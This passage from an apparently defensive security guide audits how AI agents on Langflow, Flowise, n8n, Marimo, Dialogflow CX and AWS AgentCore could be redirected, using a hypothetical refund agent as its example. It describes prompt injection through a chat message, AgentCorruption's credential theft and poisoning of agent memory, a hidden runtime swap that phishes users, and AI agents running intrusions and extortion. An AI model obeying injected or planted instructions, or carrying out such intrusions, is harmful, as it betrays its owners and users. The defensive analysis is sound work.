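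CVE-2025-3248 was in a Langflow feature that checked users' code for errors. Obsidian Security explains that the check ran parts of the code and that people without accounts could use the feature. Langflow responded by requiring a login. CVE-2026-0768 was later found in the same feature, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) states that exploiting it also requires no login. Automatic login may be part of the reason, since requiring a login does little to protect a server that logs everyone in automatically.

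Owners can configure Langflow to block custom components, but IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* describes how a logged-in user can bypass that setting through a different component. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* reports weaknesses in the security scanning of custom code, including components written by Langflow's built-in AI assistant. Such scanning is fragile because a programmer can write the same harmful instruction in many ways, and the scanner has to recognise them all.

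A better defence is to confine the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can run without reaching the rest of the server. Holm Security says Langflow has offered one since version 1.12.0. It is optional, so an owner has to check that it is on. Without it, the safest assumption for the inventory is that anyone who can edit one flow can run code on the server and so reach every other agent there.

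### Flowise

Flowise's most severe exploited flaw, CVE-2025-59528, has a CVSS score of 10. Flowise took the settings a user entered to connect an agent to an outside tool server and ran them as code. Version 3.0.6 fixed this in September 2025. VulnCheck saw the first attacks more than six months later, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs*. An owner who took three months to upgrade would have had the fix before those attacks began. ThreatCluster (2026), which summarises other outlets' reports, describes attempts as of April 6, 2026, all from a single internet address.

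VulnCheck counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers that anyone could reach over the internet. Nobody knows how many of them still ran a vulnerable version, so the count gives only an upper limit on the number of possible victims. According to Flowise's advisory, an attacker needs an API token, a kind of password for software. This seems to conflict with the flaw's CVSS score of 10, the maximum, which is reserved for flaws that need no privileges. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, owners should assume that an attacker could do without a token.

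ThreatCluster names two earlier Flowise flaws that attackers have reportedly used, CVE-2025-8943 and CVE-2025-26319. According to CraftedSignal, the first patch for CVE-2025-8943 blocked a list of dangerous settings, but the list was incomplete, so outsiders could still run code on versions up to 3.1.2 without logging in.

In Flowise's CSV Agent, a model answers questions about a spreadsheet by writing and running Python. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail*, prompt injection in a message to such an agent can cause the model to write malicious code that gets past Flowise's filter and runs without a sandbox. An outsider could therefore take control of the server with a single chat message and change the agent for everyone who uses it.

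Wiz's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) rates the flaw 9.5 and says an attacker can exploit it without logging in. It credits the discovery to Dre Cura of TrendAI Research, so the flaw was found through research rather than an attack. Version 3.1.3 fixes it. Flowise had already patched a prompt injection flaw in the same component in version 3.1.0. GitHub's *Flowise* (2026) disclosed that earlier flaw on April 15, and the new one became public 15 weeks later.

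According to the list in Action1's *CVE-2026-69264*, version 3.1.3 fixed at least 13 other flaws with critical scores. The previous release, 3.1.2, had fixed CVE-2026-46442, which scores 9.4. Averlon's *CVE-2026-46442* explains that anyone with a login or an API key could break out of the sandbox where Flowise ran users' JavaScript, unless the owner had connected a separate sandbox service, which most installations lacked. An owner whose Flowise server runs any version before 3.1.3 has reason to investigate.

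### What intruders did on these servers

Most of the evidence comes from decoys, where most intruders were looking for credentials. In the two days after Langflow published CVE-2026-33017, Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses. Four were used only to test whether the flaw worked. The most thorough intruder copied the server's environment settings, which typically hold database passwords and keys for cloud and AI services, and then searched for databases and files of secrets. On one of VulnCheck's decoys, an intruder who got in on May 20 installed remote-access software and ran a program to collect credentials ten days later. SecurityWeek reported that VulnCheck also saw attackers seeking credentials in more than 360 attempts to exploit CVE-2026-0768.

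Attackers still exploit old flaws. *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a page by the security company Intruder, collects social media posts about the flaw of that name. Posts from November 2026 describe an attacker using it against a VulnCheck decoy to look for AI keys, 19 months after the flaw became public.

Another of the intruders VulnCheck described wanted computing power, and broke in on April 22, started mining cryptocurrency on May 29 and switched off the server's audit log on June 10. The intruder was still active on June 25. Because the log was off, a lack of suspicious entries after June 10 would not have been evidence that the intruder had left.

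Other attackers have built botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, including one that spread through CVE-2025-3248, according to Trend Micro research cited by Obsidian Security. TrendAI (2026) ran decoys from May 2025 to July 2026, recorded 1,180 attempts on Langflow's code-checking feature and identified a program, LF3, that loads further malware. VPN Central's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* describes a case Sysdig investigated in which intruders stole AWS keys through Langflow and then explored the victim's cloud account, possibly to run models on Bedrock at the owner's expense. If a stolen key carries a permission such as UpdateAgent, the thief could also edit agents on Bedrock, though the reports don't describe anyone doing so.

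In the most destructive case, which Sysdig reported in July 2026, an AI agent carried out an extortion attack (ManageEngine, 2026). The agent got in through CVE-2025-3248, collected credentials and moved to a separate production server, where it encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records. It displayed the encryption key once and never stored it, so paying a ransom might not have recovered the records.

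### Whether anyone changed an agent

Searches up to early December 2026 found no public report of an intruder altering an existing flow or prompt on a Langflow or Flowise server. A few cases come close. The scanners that Sysdig observed created new, empty flows on the decoys. The timeline from Reiter and colleagues records that the cryptocurrency miner executed a "PocSuite3 flow", apparently to scan for other targets with a tool of that name. In the extortion case, the attacker made configuration records unreadable, which an owner notices quickly. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion on other AI platforms that involved intercepting model-provider keys as owners entered them. This probably requires changing the running platform, but not any agent's instructions.

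Control of the server would have been enough to redirect the agent. On Sysdig's decoys, the intruders' commands ran under Langflow's account. Langflow uses that account to save flows, so an intruder with the same access could presumably change a saved flow. On the shop's server, that flow would include the system prompt and, if the shop kept it there, the $200 ceiling.

Some flaws offer a more direct route to redirecting agents. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* lists "unsafe configuration changes" among the possible effects of one group of flaws. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Flowise* describes a flaw that could let a logged-in user take over AI assistants in other teams' workspaces, and notes that no attacks on it have been reported. The head of the security company Acalvio predicted to SC Media that "poisoned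 pipelines" and "compromised tool-calls" could do more damage than the original break-ins.

The lack of cases is fairly good evidence that mass attackers are not redirecting agents. VulnCheck's decoys alone recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts, and the intruders whose conduct VulnCheck and Sysdig describe in detail went after keys, computing power or further targets. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence about an attacker who wants to redirect one particular company's agent, because a decoy has no customers and no refunds to steal.

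Such an attacker would also be harder to catch. Sysdig's recommended detection rules flag intruders who read password files, download programs or contact suspicious servers. Someone could log in through the automatic superuser account and edit a sentence of the refund agent's prompt without doing any of those things.

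## Assessing automation platforms and notebooks

An intruder can take the shop's money without editing the refund agent's prompt if the same server stores the key to the payment service. Automation platforms store many such keys because they are built to link a company's applications. In n8n, for example, a workflow is a chain of steps called nodes, many of which log in to other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers* lists Google Drive, Salesforce, OpenAI and software-release pipelines among the systems n8n connects to.

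An agent on such a platform acts through these connections. Suppose the shop moves its refund agent to n8n and keeps the $200 ceiling as a rule in the workflow. The rule limits the agent, but someone who copies the payment key can use it from another computer to pay out whatever the payment service allows.

### Why control of the server exposes the credentials

n8n encrypts the credentials it stores. Raj and Plate (2026), in *n8mare on auth street*, trace what happens to them. The two work for Endor Labs, a company that checks software packages for security problems. When a user saves a login, n8n encrypts it, writes it to a database and puts only a reference to it in the workflow. When the workflow runs, n8n follows the reference, decrypts the login with a master key and hands it to the node in readable form.

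The server therefore needs access to the master key so that workflows can run overnight without someone there to type it in. Encryption protects the shop if a thief gets only a copy of the database, such as an old backup, but it does little against someone who can run code on the server, because that person can also read the master key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Zero-Click Flaw in n8n Allows Full Server Compromise* quotes researchers at the security company Pillar Security calling this step "straightforward".

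One master key decrypts every credential on the server, so a flaw that lets an attacker in through the marketing team's newsletter workflow can also expose the payment key, even if marketing has never shared anything with the team that owns that key.

### n8n's record

n8n has disclosed serious flaws at a steady rate since December 2025. In March 2026, heise online's *Two critical malicious code vulnerabilities threaten automation platform n8n* noted that security updates had been coming out twice a month. If a company takes about 20 days to install a patch, the median that Sysdig gave, the next update will usually be out before it has installed the last one.

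The table covers ten of the flaws. The first two are open to outsiders, and the rest need some kind of account.

| Flaw | Who can use it | Effect | Fixed versions | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-21858 | Anyone, if the server has a certain kind of upload form | Read files, and in some cases take over the server | 1.121.0 | January 7, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-27493 | Anyone, if a public form repeats visitors' input back to them | Run code, in combination with a second flaw | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 | February 25, 2026 |
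| CVE-2025-68613 | A workflow editor | Run code | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 | December 19, 2025 |
| CVE-2026-25049 | A workflow editor | Run code | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 | February 4, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-27577 | A logged-in user | Run code | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 | February 25, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33663 | A logged-in user | Intercept unencrypted credentials | 1.123.27, 2.13.3, 2.14.1 | March 25, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-59207 | A user who may use a shared credential but not read it | Send the credential to an outside server | 2.27.4, 2.28.1 | July 9, 2026 |
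| CVE-2026-65015 | A user with view-only access to a project | Run any node and reach credentials | 2.30.1 | July 22, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-85166 | A workflow editor | Send out a credential that belongs to someone else | 2.35.4, 2.36.2 | September 3, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-86996 | A user who can build an agent | Call a restricted workflow and read its results | 2.37.7, 2.38.2 | September 8, 2026 |

### Flaws open to anyone

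CVE-2026-21858, nicknamed Ni8mare, has the maximum CVSS score of 10. The security company Cyera reported it to n8n on November 9, 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n*. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) confirms that n8n released a fixed version on November 18 but did not publish its advisory until January 7, 2026. Owners who installed the November release as a routine upgrade were therefore protected before they heard of the flaw, while those who waited for the advisory ran a vulnerable server for another 50 days.

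Accounts of its effect also differ. CyberScoop's article describes full remote code execution without a login, while Rapid7 describes an attack in stages. The server must have a web form that accepts uploads without checking their content type. An outsider can use that form to read files on the server, and may be able to use those files to pose as an administrator. To run code, the outsider then needs a second flaw, one that normally requires an account to exploit.

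This probably explains why the two also recommend different versions. Version 1.121.0 fixes the upload flaw, but CVE-2025-68613, one of the flaws that can serve as the second stage, is fixed in 1.121.1, and a third flaw, CVE-2026-21877, in 1.121.3. An owner who stopped at 1.121.0 was protected from strangers who relied on the upload form but still exposed to anyone with a login.

Cyera estimated that about 100,000 servers were affected, and CyberScoop reported no known attacks in January. Intel 471, a threat-intelligence company, counted 71,537 n8n servers exposed to the internet on March 16. Neither figure shows how many servers had a suitable form.

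CVE-2026-27493 also depends on a form. n8n workflows can contain expressions, which are small formulas. If a multi-page form repeated a visitor's answer on a later page, n8n could treat the answer as an expression and evaluate it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27493 Detail* adds that to run code on the server, an attacker needs a second flaw that lets an expression escape n8n's sandbox. CVE-2026-27577, which n8n fixed in the same versions, was one such flaw.

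*Zero Click Unauthenticated RCE in n8n* (Cohen, 2026) reports that a Pillar Security scan found over 50,000 forms that might be vulnerable. Customers of n8n's own cloud service were protected by the time Cohen wrote, on March 11, but anyone hosting n8n themselves had to upgrade. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *n8n security advisory (AV26-176)* (2026) dates the fix to February 25, so they had two weeks to upgrade before the details came out.

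A shop can't put its returns form behind a firewall, because customers have to reach it. If the form's second page displays the customer's name, the form may well meet the condition for CVE-2026-27493.

### Flaws that need an account

CVE-2025-68613 was also a failure to isolate expressions, but the attacker needed a login to write the expression into a workflow. NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* lists "modification of workflows" among the possible effects. If the workflow contains an agent, that would include changing the agent's prompt or tools.

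In February, n8n disclosed CVE-2026-25049, a flaw that let attackers get around the December fix. Fatih Çelik, who had reported the original flaw, said the two "could be considered the same vulnerability", according to The Hacker News. Cris Staicu of Endor Labs explains that n8n's safety check expected text. The programming language enforces that expectation when developers compile the program, but not on values supplied while it runs, so an attacker could get past the check by supplying something other than text. A company that had installed the December fix was still vulnerable to anyone who could edit its workflows, and it had no public notice of this for 47 days after the first disclosure.

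CSA Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in n8n Platform* (2026) describes another such case from spring, CVE-2026-44791, which bypasses an earlier fix to the node that handles XML files. An owner working out which flaws a server had on a given date should therefore count a flaw as patched only if the server was also patched against any later bypass.

Requiring an account also protects a server less than it seems to. The security company SecureLayer7 points out that an attacker could use CVE-2026-25049 to build a workflow that anyone on the internet can trigger. The attacker would need to log in only once, perhaps with a password stolen from a developer, and could then run commands from outside without logging in again. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told The Hacker News that "if you can create a workflow, you can own the server". For the inventory, anyone who can edit workflows on an unpatched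 n8n server counts as able to change every agent on it.

A company that can't upgrade immediately can limit editing to people it fully trusts and restrict what the server can reach on the network. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (2026) recommends both for CVE-2026-25049, but only as short-term measures.

n8n fixed seven more flaws on March 25. Geordie AI (2026) reports that the critical ones needed only a valid account, and that n8n's security team first posted the full list on the community forum of Cloudron, a product for hosting applications. An owner who relied on the security press might have missed the announcement, though the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *n8n security advisory (AV26-278)* (2026) came out the same day.

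### Agent features that bypassed older rules

Several of the flaws from July and September have a common cause. n8n's newer agent features let users reach workflows and credentials without applying the platform's existing rules about who could use them.

CVE-2026-86996 is the clearest case. Users can restrict which workflows may call a given n8n workflow. According to GCVE, n8n enforced this restriction for ordinary calls between workflows, but not when a user attached the restricted workflow to an agent as a tool. A user who could build an agent could therefore call the restricted workflow and read its output.

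Suppose the shop has a separate workflow for refunds above $200, and only the managers' approval workflow may call it. On a vulnerable server, someone with permission to build agents could give a new agent the refund workflow as a tool and ask it for a $2,000 refund. No manager would see the request, and the refund agent's configuration would not change. The flaw's CVSS score is only 5.3, because the score can't reflect what a particular company's restricted workflow does. CISA's assessment on September 9 recorded no exploitation.

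The other cases concern credentials:

- An n8n user can share a credential for use in workflows without letting colleagues read it, and can limit the web domains that may receive it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59207* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that agents ignored the domain limit when a user pointed one of their tools at another address.
- A user with view-only access to a project could chat with an agent that had nodes as tools, and through it run any node and reach secrets. NVD's *CVE-2026-65015* (2026) attributes this to a missing permission check.
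- A workflow editor could insert a reference to someone else's credential in a tool that runs a small workflow of its own. Lutra Security's *n8n before 2.36.2 Credential Exfiltration via Workflow Tool Node* (2026) explains that the secret could leak later, when a person entitled to the credential ran the workflow.

In the second case, if the agent can run any node for whoever is chatting with it, a viewer who can chat is in effect an editor. An administrator might reasonably let everyone who can view the project chat with the agent, because chatting looks harmless.

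Another July flaw affected n8n's feature for testing workflows. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56776* (2026) reports that a user with read-only access could start a real test run, which could change data in connected systems. If the shop tests its agent with 50 sample requests while the payment tool is live, a read-only user could trigger up to 50 real payments.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *n8n security advisory (AV26-880)* (2026), from September 3, gives a minimum version for each release line, including 2.35.4 and 2.36.2. GCVE's entry for CVE-2026-86996, published five days later, lists every version before 2.37.7 as affected, so an owner on 2.36.2 would have met the advisory's minimum and still had the flaw. K-Pulse 360's *Bulletin de sécurité n8n AV26-1160 alerte* (2026) reports that the Canadian centre issued another n8n bulletin in November, so September's versions are no longer a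 safe target either.

### Malicious community nodes

A fully patched n8n server can still run an attacker's code if somebody installs it. Users can add community nodes, which other people write and publish on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. Nobody reviews the code before npm lists it. Once installed, a community node appears in the workflow editor next to the official ones.

In January 2026, Endor Labs found one that posed as a connection to Google Ads. It asked the user for Google Ads credentials through an ordinary-looking form, and n8n encrypted and stored them as usual. When the workflow ran, n8n decrypted the credentials and handed them to the node, which sent them to the attacker's server. Raj and Plate were able to reconstruct the original code because the attacker had accidentally published files that mapped back to it. The node took these items:

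- the developer token, which identifies software to Google's advertising service
- the client ID and client secret of the user's application
- the refresh token, which gives lasting access without another login
- the advertising account's number
- the server's name and hardware address.

Community nodes run without a sandbox and with the same access as n8n itself, so this one could have read the server's files and settings. Endor Labs reports only the theft of the Google Ads credentials and details of the machine, and does not report a changed workflow.

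A malicious node is well placed to redirect an agent because it is already a step in the workflow, and an agent that uses it as a tool will generally trust what it returns. A fake parcel-tracking node could steal the courier password, or it could report every parcel as late. Those false reports, an example of what MITRE calls tool poisoning, would lead the agent to approve refunds it should refuse.

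By January 13, Endor Labs had listed nine malicious packages. The most popular had 3,498 downloads a week, but automated scanners and mirrors also download packages, so this isn't a count of victims. The tactic continued into the summer. OSV's *MAL-2026-10999* (2026) describes a July package that imitated a part of n8n and read the files where Amazon's and Google's tools keep cloud credentials. Its node did nothing, but the malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded the package, so a user could lose the credentials without putting the node in a workflow.

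Owners of self-hosted servers can turn off community nodes with a single setting (The Hacker News, 2026). If the shop depends on a community node, a developer should read its code and install only the version they read.

### Attacks on automation servers

Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, reported the first known attempts to exploit CVE-2025-68613. In *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform*, Lefton (2026) describes how the Zerobot botnet tried the flaw against Akamai's decoy servers from mid-January. The attackers wanted to add the machines to the botnet, which otherwise goes after targets such as routers. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on March 11, about eight weeks after the attempts began. Exploiting the flaw requires a login, so the attempts on decoys don't show that the botnet got into any company's server.

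In December 2026, VulnCheck listed a second n8n flaw, CVE-2026-72772, as exploited. CISA had not done so, and Torres's *n8n n8n* (2026) repeats the listing without confirming the attacks. The flaw lets an attacker log in as any existing user, but only if the owner has turned on a feature that accepts logins from another application and the attacker has a login token from a source the server trusts. Versions 2.31.5 and 2.32.1 fix it. This flaw is more worrying for redirection than a botnet, because an intruder logged in as one of the shop's developers could edit the prompt and the change would appear under that developer's name.

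Attackers have also targeted other automation platforms. Markovic (2026) reported on the news site Help Net Security in November that attackers were breaking into unprotected Node-RED servers. They installed a bot and webshells, which are hidden pages that let an intruder return later. None of these reports describes a changed workflow or agent, but a webshell could survive an upgrade.

### How a notebook becomes part of an agent

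A notebook can gradually become part of a live system. Data analysts and developers seldom think of notebooks this way because they use them to try things out.

An analyst at the shop might open a notebook to test how well the agent finds passages in the refund policy, and paste in a key for the model and a password for the order system. The notebook splits the policy into passages and builds a searchable index. The results are good, so the team connects the agent to that index. The policy changes now and then, so the analyst schedules the notebook to rebuild the index every night. Nobody decided to put a notebook into production, but the refund agent now answers from whatever the notebook wrote the night before. An intruder who edits one line of the notebook can change a 30-day return window to 365 days without touching the agent or the original policy file.

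Jupyter, the best-known notebook software, saves results in the same file as the code. If the analyst once printed the order-system password to check it, the password stays in the file until someone clears the result, and anyone who receives a copy before then can read it. A Jupyter server is also built to run its users' code, so an intruder who gets past the login can run code without exploiting another flaw.

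Code in a cloud notebook runs with the permissions of a role in the company's cloud account. An administrator may have chosen a broad role so that analysts wouldn't have to keep asking for access. The role's name can be misleading, as XM Cyber found with the "Viewer" role on Google's Vertex AI, so the shop should check what the role can actually read and write.

### The Marimo break-ins

Marimo is a newer open-source notebook for Python. On April 8, 2026, its maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-39987 (CVSS score 9.3). Marimo includes a terminal for typing commands to the server, but the terminal's connection did not check for a login, so anyone who could reach the notebook over the network could run commands on the machine. The Hacker News (2026) gives 0.20.4 as the last affected version and 0.23.0 as the fix, so owners with a version in between should upgrade as well.

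An attacker worked out how to exploit the Marimo flaw from the advisory alone and was using it about nine hours after disclosure, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Marimo Flaw Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure*. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on April 23, 15 days after disclosure, according to GCVE.

Sysdig later described a break-in that shows how far an intruder can get from one notebook. The Hacker News (2026) reports these steps:

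1. The attacker got into a Marimo notebook that was open to the internet and copied two cloud credentials from the machine.
2. With those credentials, the attacker fetched a private login key from AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's vault for passwords and keys.
3. The key opened a gateway server to the internal network.
4. From there, the attacker copied the whole of an internal database in under two minutes.

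An AI agent carried out the work after the initial break-in, which may be part of the reason it went so quickly.

The report gives strong evidence that credentials and data were stolen, but it describes no change to an agent. The same route could lead to redirection, depending on what the credentials allow. In this case the attacker copied a database, but could have changed prompts if the database had held them and the login had allowed writing.

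In the Bedrock version of the refund agent, the shop kept its passwords in a vault. This is safer than keeping them in a notebook, but if the notebook's role can read the vault, an intruder in the notebook can read it too.

### A checklist for an automation platform

Suppose the refund agent runs on the shop's own n8n server. The shop upgraded to 2.36.2 in September and hasn't upgraded since.

| Check | What the shop finds | What to do |
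|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.36.2, which still has CVE-2026-86996 | Install the newest release |
| Public forms | A two-page returns form greets customers by name | Find out when the shop installed February's fix, and investigate the time before it |
| Workflow editors | Five developers, three support managers and a former contractor | Keep the developers, give the managers view-only access and close the contractor's account |
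| Agent builders and users | Everyone with an account can build agents and chat with them | Limit building to developers, and limit chatting to people who could safely use every tool the agent has |
| Stored credentials | 14, including those for payroll and advertising | Move the agent to a server that holds only its own three |
| Payment key | It can refund any amount | Ask the payment service for a key with a $200 limit |
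| Community nodes | One, a parcel tracker | Replace it with a built-in node and turn community nodes off |
| Test runs | They use the live payment tool | Connect them to a dummy payment service |

The second row can mean a lot of work. If the shop installed February's fix on March 20, its form had a publicly known flaw for 23 days. At 400 requests a day, the agent made 9,200 decisions in that time. The shop should also assume that an intruder could have read all 14 credentials, and replace them.

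### A checklist for a notebook

The analyst's notebook runs on Marimo 0.20.4, on a cloud machine that the analyst set up in March.

| Check | What the shop finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Anyone on the internet can open its address | Take it offline, and treat the machine as possibly compromised since April 8 at the latest |
| Version | 0.20.4, the last one listed as affected | Rebuild the machine with the newest release |
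| What it writes | The policy index that the agent searches every day | Move this job into a script that a second person has reviewed |
| Cloud role | The analyst's own, which can read the whole vault | Create a role that can read the policy file and write the index, and nothing else |
| Keys in the file | A model key in the code and the order-system password in a saved result | Remove and replace both |
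| Copies | A colleague's copy also rebuilds the index, on Sundays | Stop the schedule and withdraw the copy's access |

An inventory that starts from n8n's settings screen would show the policy index but probably not the two notebooks that write to it. To find them, the shop has to list every identity that has written to the index in the past few months.

The shop should probably limit the payment key and narrow the notebook's role before making the other changes. Upgrades fix only known flaws, but a key that can't refund more than $200 at a time limits the damage even if an intruder gets in through an unreported flaw.

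## Assessing managed cloud platforms

If the shop moves its refund agent to a managed cloud service, it no longer has to keep up with n8n's frequent updates, because the provider patches the servers for all its customers. But if the shop suspects that one of Google's or Amazon's servers is compromised, it can check only the settings screen and whatever the provider logs, whereas the owner of a Langflow server can take it offline and examine every file.

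### How responsibility is divided

The provider looks after the machines, the network between them and the program that runs an agent from its configuration. The customer writes the configuration, decides who may edit it and chooses what the agent may access.

Default settings fall between the provider's responsibility and the customer's. The provider chooses them, but they apply to the customer's data, and a customer in a hurry may never look at them. Researchers found overly broad defaults at Amazon and Google, and both companies' responses relied partly on their documentation.

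*Double Agents*, a study of Google's Vertex AI by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, illustrates how much a customer can't see. Google Cloud groups a customer's resources into projects, but each agent deployed on Vertex AI's Agent Engine runs in a separate project that Google creates and manages, outside the customer's own. The service behind the agent is in another Google project. The shop would see the agent's settings and its own stored files, but not the machine that runs the agent or the files that Google keeps there.

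A managed service can still leave some patching to the customer. AWS's March bulletin *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) describes a flaw in the starter toolkit that developers use to set up agents on AgentCore, Amazon's newer agent service. In versions before 0.1.13, an outsider might have been able to insert code while the toolkit was building an agent, and that code could then run in the agent's runtime. Version 0.1.13 fixes the flaw, but developers have to install it themselves.

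### Rogue Agent in Google's Dialogflow CX

Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building text and voice chatbots. A developer writes a playbook that sets out how a conversation should go, and can add Code Blocks, which contain Python code that runs during the conversation. A Code Block might look up an order or check a refund against a limit. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (July 7, 2026) describes a flaw that let someone who could edit one chatbot take control of others.

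The attacker needed only the dialogflow.playbooks.update permission, which an administrator can grant for a whole project or for just one agent. A playbook can contain code, so anyone with this permission could also run code on Google's servers, even if it was granted for only one agent. An administrator who granted it that way would reasonably assume that the holder could damage only that agent.

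Within a project, all the agents that used Code Blocks ran them in one shared environment, which Google managed and customers could neither see into nor control. Code running there could change system files, including the program that executed the Code Blocks, so one agent's code could replace that program for all of them. If the shop had let a junior developer edit only its lunch-menu bot, that developer could have taken over the refund agent too, provided both used Code Blocks.

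The replacement program could read each full conversation and send it to an outside server. It could also make the agent return any text, which would look to the user like the model's own reply. In the attack that Varonis built, the agent asked users to log in again, and the attacker collected their passwords from the next message. A customer of the shop who asked about a late parcel could have seen that request in the usual chat window. If the shop had put its $200 ceiling in a Code Block, the attacker could presumably have skipped that check too.

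The attack did not require the model to misbehave or the attacker to edit its prompt. Once the shared program was in place, the attacker could also restore the original Code Block. A reviewer would then have found that the settings screen, the stored configuration and the published version all matched what the owner had approved, even though the runtime was doing something else.

Varonis calls the malicious code persistent but does not say how long it would last. Google ran the environment on Cloud Run, a service that adds and removes copies of a program as demand changes. A new copy would presumably have started without the malicious code, so an intruder might have had to repeat the attack from time to time.

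### What the Dialogflow logs recorded

Google's logs did not record the replacement of the shared program or the code the attacker added to it. They could record that somebody had updated a playbook, but not exactly what they changed. To a customer, the attack would have looked like one or two routine edits.

Network restrictions would not have helped much either. Google's VPC Service Controls put a perimeter around a customer's cloud services to stop data from leaving, but Code Blocks ran outside it with open access to the internet. Varonis used them to exchange data with an outside server even though the perimeter protected the agent itself. The researchers also obtained credentials for one of Google's own accounts from the shared environment, though that account had few privileges.

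Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first update in April 2026 and completed the fix in June, about seven months after the report. Customers had nothing to install. Until Varonis published its account in July, customers who didn't know about the flaw had no particular reason to restrict the permission or avoid Code Blocks.

Varonis and Google recommend that customers check their present configuration and go back through past playbook updates. Varonis suggests three searches:

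- Look for updates by people who rarely make them, from unusual IP addresses or at odd hours.
- Read the error messages of failed requests, because malicious code may have caused some of them.
- Open every playbook in the console and confirm that somebody approved each Code Block in it.

The last search would catch only what Varonis calls a "sloppy attacker", since a careful one would have restored the original code. The first search is more promising because a careful attacker would normally have made two updates, one to add the code and one to remove it, so the shop could look for pairs of edits close together. If its developers change playbooks twice a week, the seven months contain about 60 updates, which one person could check in an afternoon. This works only if the shop was logging those updates and has kept the records.

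Varonis tested the flaw only in its own Google Cloud environment and is not aware that anyone exploited it before the fix. The lack of known exploitation is less reassuring than it would be for a self-hosted product, because outsiders can't watch Google's runtime the way VulnCheck and Sysdig can watch intruders break into decoy Langflow servers. Google is much better placed than its customers to find out whether anyone tampered with the runtime.

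### AgentCorruption in Amazon's AgentCore

Zenity, which worked with MITRE on MITRE's catalogue of agent techniques, published a second attack, AgentCorruption, on October 8, 2026. The attack began with an ordinary chat, so it could have succeeded even against a company that restricted editing permissions as tightly as possible.

AgentCore separates agents better than Dialogflow's shared environment did, because each agent runs in its own small virtual machine. A metadata service inside that machine gives software temporary credentials for the agent's role in the customer's AWS account. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Zenity's researchers built a simple agent that could make web requests, then asked it in a chat to collect its own credentials and send them to an outside server, which it did. The attack worked equally well with a tool for running commands. Zenity concluded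 that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level".

The credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer. How much damage they could do depended on the role, and the default role covered every AgentCore resource in the same account and region (an AWS region is a group of data centres in one part of the world). With it, the researchers could do the following:

- list all the agents and download their source code
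- call internal agents that the owner had never meant to make public
- read users' private conversations
- change agents' conversation history and long-term memory
- fetch keys and secrets for connected services.

Zenity (2026) calls the last stage of the attack "persistent manipulation of agent behavior". The researchers added instructions to other agents' long-term memory. Before every reply, each agent was to fetch a web page the researchers controlled and follow the instructions there. These memory entries stay until somebody deletes them, whereas stolen credentials expire within hours. An attacker could also keep changing the instructions on the page without accessing the AWS account again.

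This is the clearest published demonstration of redirection on a managed service. The victim's system prompt and tools stay as the owner approved them, and users keep talking to what looks like the company's own agent. Suppose the shop also ran a public product-advice bot on AgentCore, with a tool for making web requests. An outsider could have chatted with that bot and then planted a note in the refund agent's memory saying that certain customers were pre-approved. The shop's inventory lists the refund agent as the only direct writer to its own memory, but with the default role, every other AgentCore agent in the same region could also have written to it directly.

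### Amazon's changes and its answer

Zenity reported the problem with credentials on December 25, 2025, and the broad default role on January 12, 2026. On February 14, AWS moved AgentCore to a version of the metadata service that requires a session token. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) explains that this makes the credentials much harder to obtain with a simple web request. In April, AWS closed the first report as "informative".

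AWS took longer to restrict the default role. Zenity found the role unchanged on June 22. When Zenity checked again on September 29, the role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or fetch secrets from Amazon's vault, and AWS had narrowed other permissions. Zenity doesn't know which day AWS made the changes, so the broad role remained the default for between 161 and 260 days after Zenity reported it.

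AWS does not consider this a vulnerability, and a spokesperson quoted by Cornelißen described the research as "expected and documented behavior". AWS has a point, because customers could always give an agent a narrower role of their own, which would have limited the damage to that agent. But AWS later removed several permissions from the default role, which suggests that most agents did not need them.

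Zenity sells protection for agents on AgentCore, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but Unit 42 found much the same problem in the roles that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates automatically. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* reports that those roles let any agent read and alter every other agent's memory. According to Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, AWS's documentation now describes the automatic roles as intended for development and testing. The documentation also advises users to replace the toolkit with a newer program. A small company that followed the quickest route to a working agent could easily have put one of these roles into production.

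A company that deployed its agents under the older default may still be using the broader role. The role sits in the customer's own account, so a narrower default for new agents doesn't necessarily change a role that the toolkit created last year. Spcnet.it likewise describes the safer metadata service as the default for new deployments. Customers with older agents should check the role's permissions themselves and redeploy any agent that still uses the old service.

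Spcnet.it reports no known attacks and found no CVE number for AgentCorruption. A company that looks for risks by searching CVE lists would therefore have missed it.

### What an AWS customer can see and restrict

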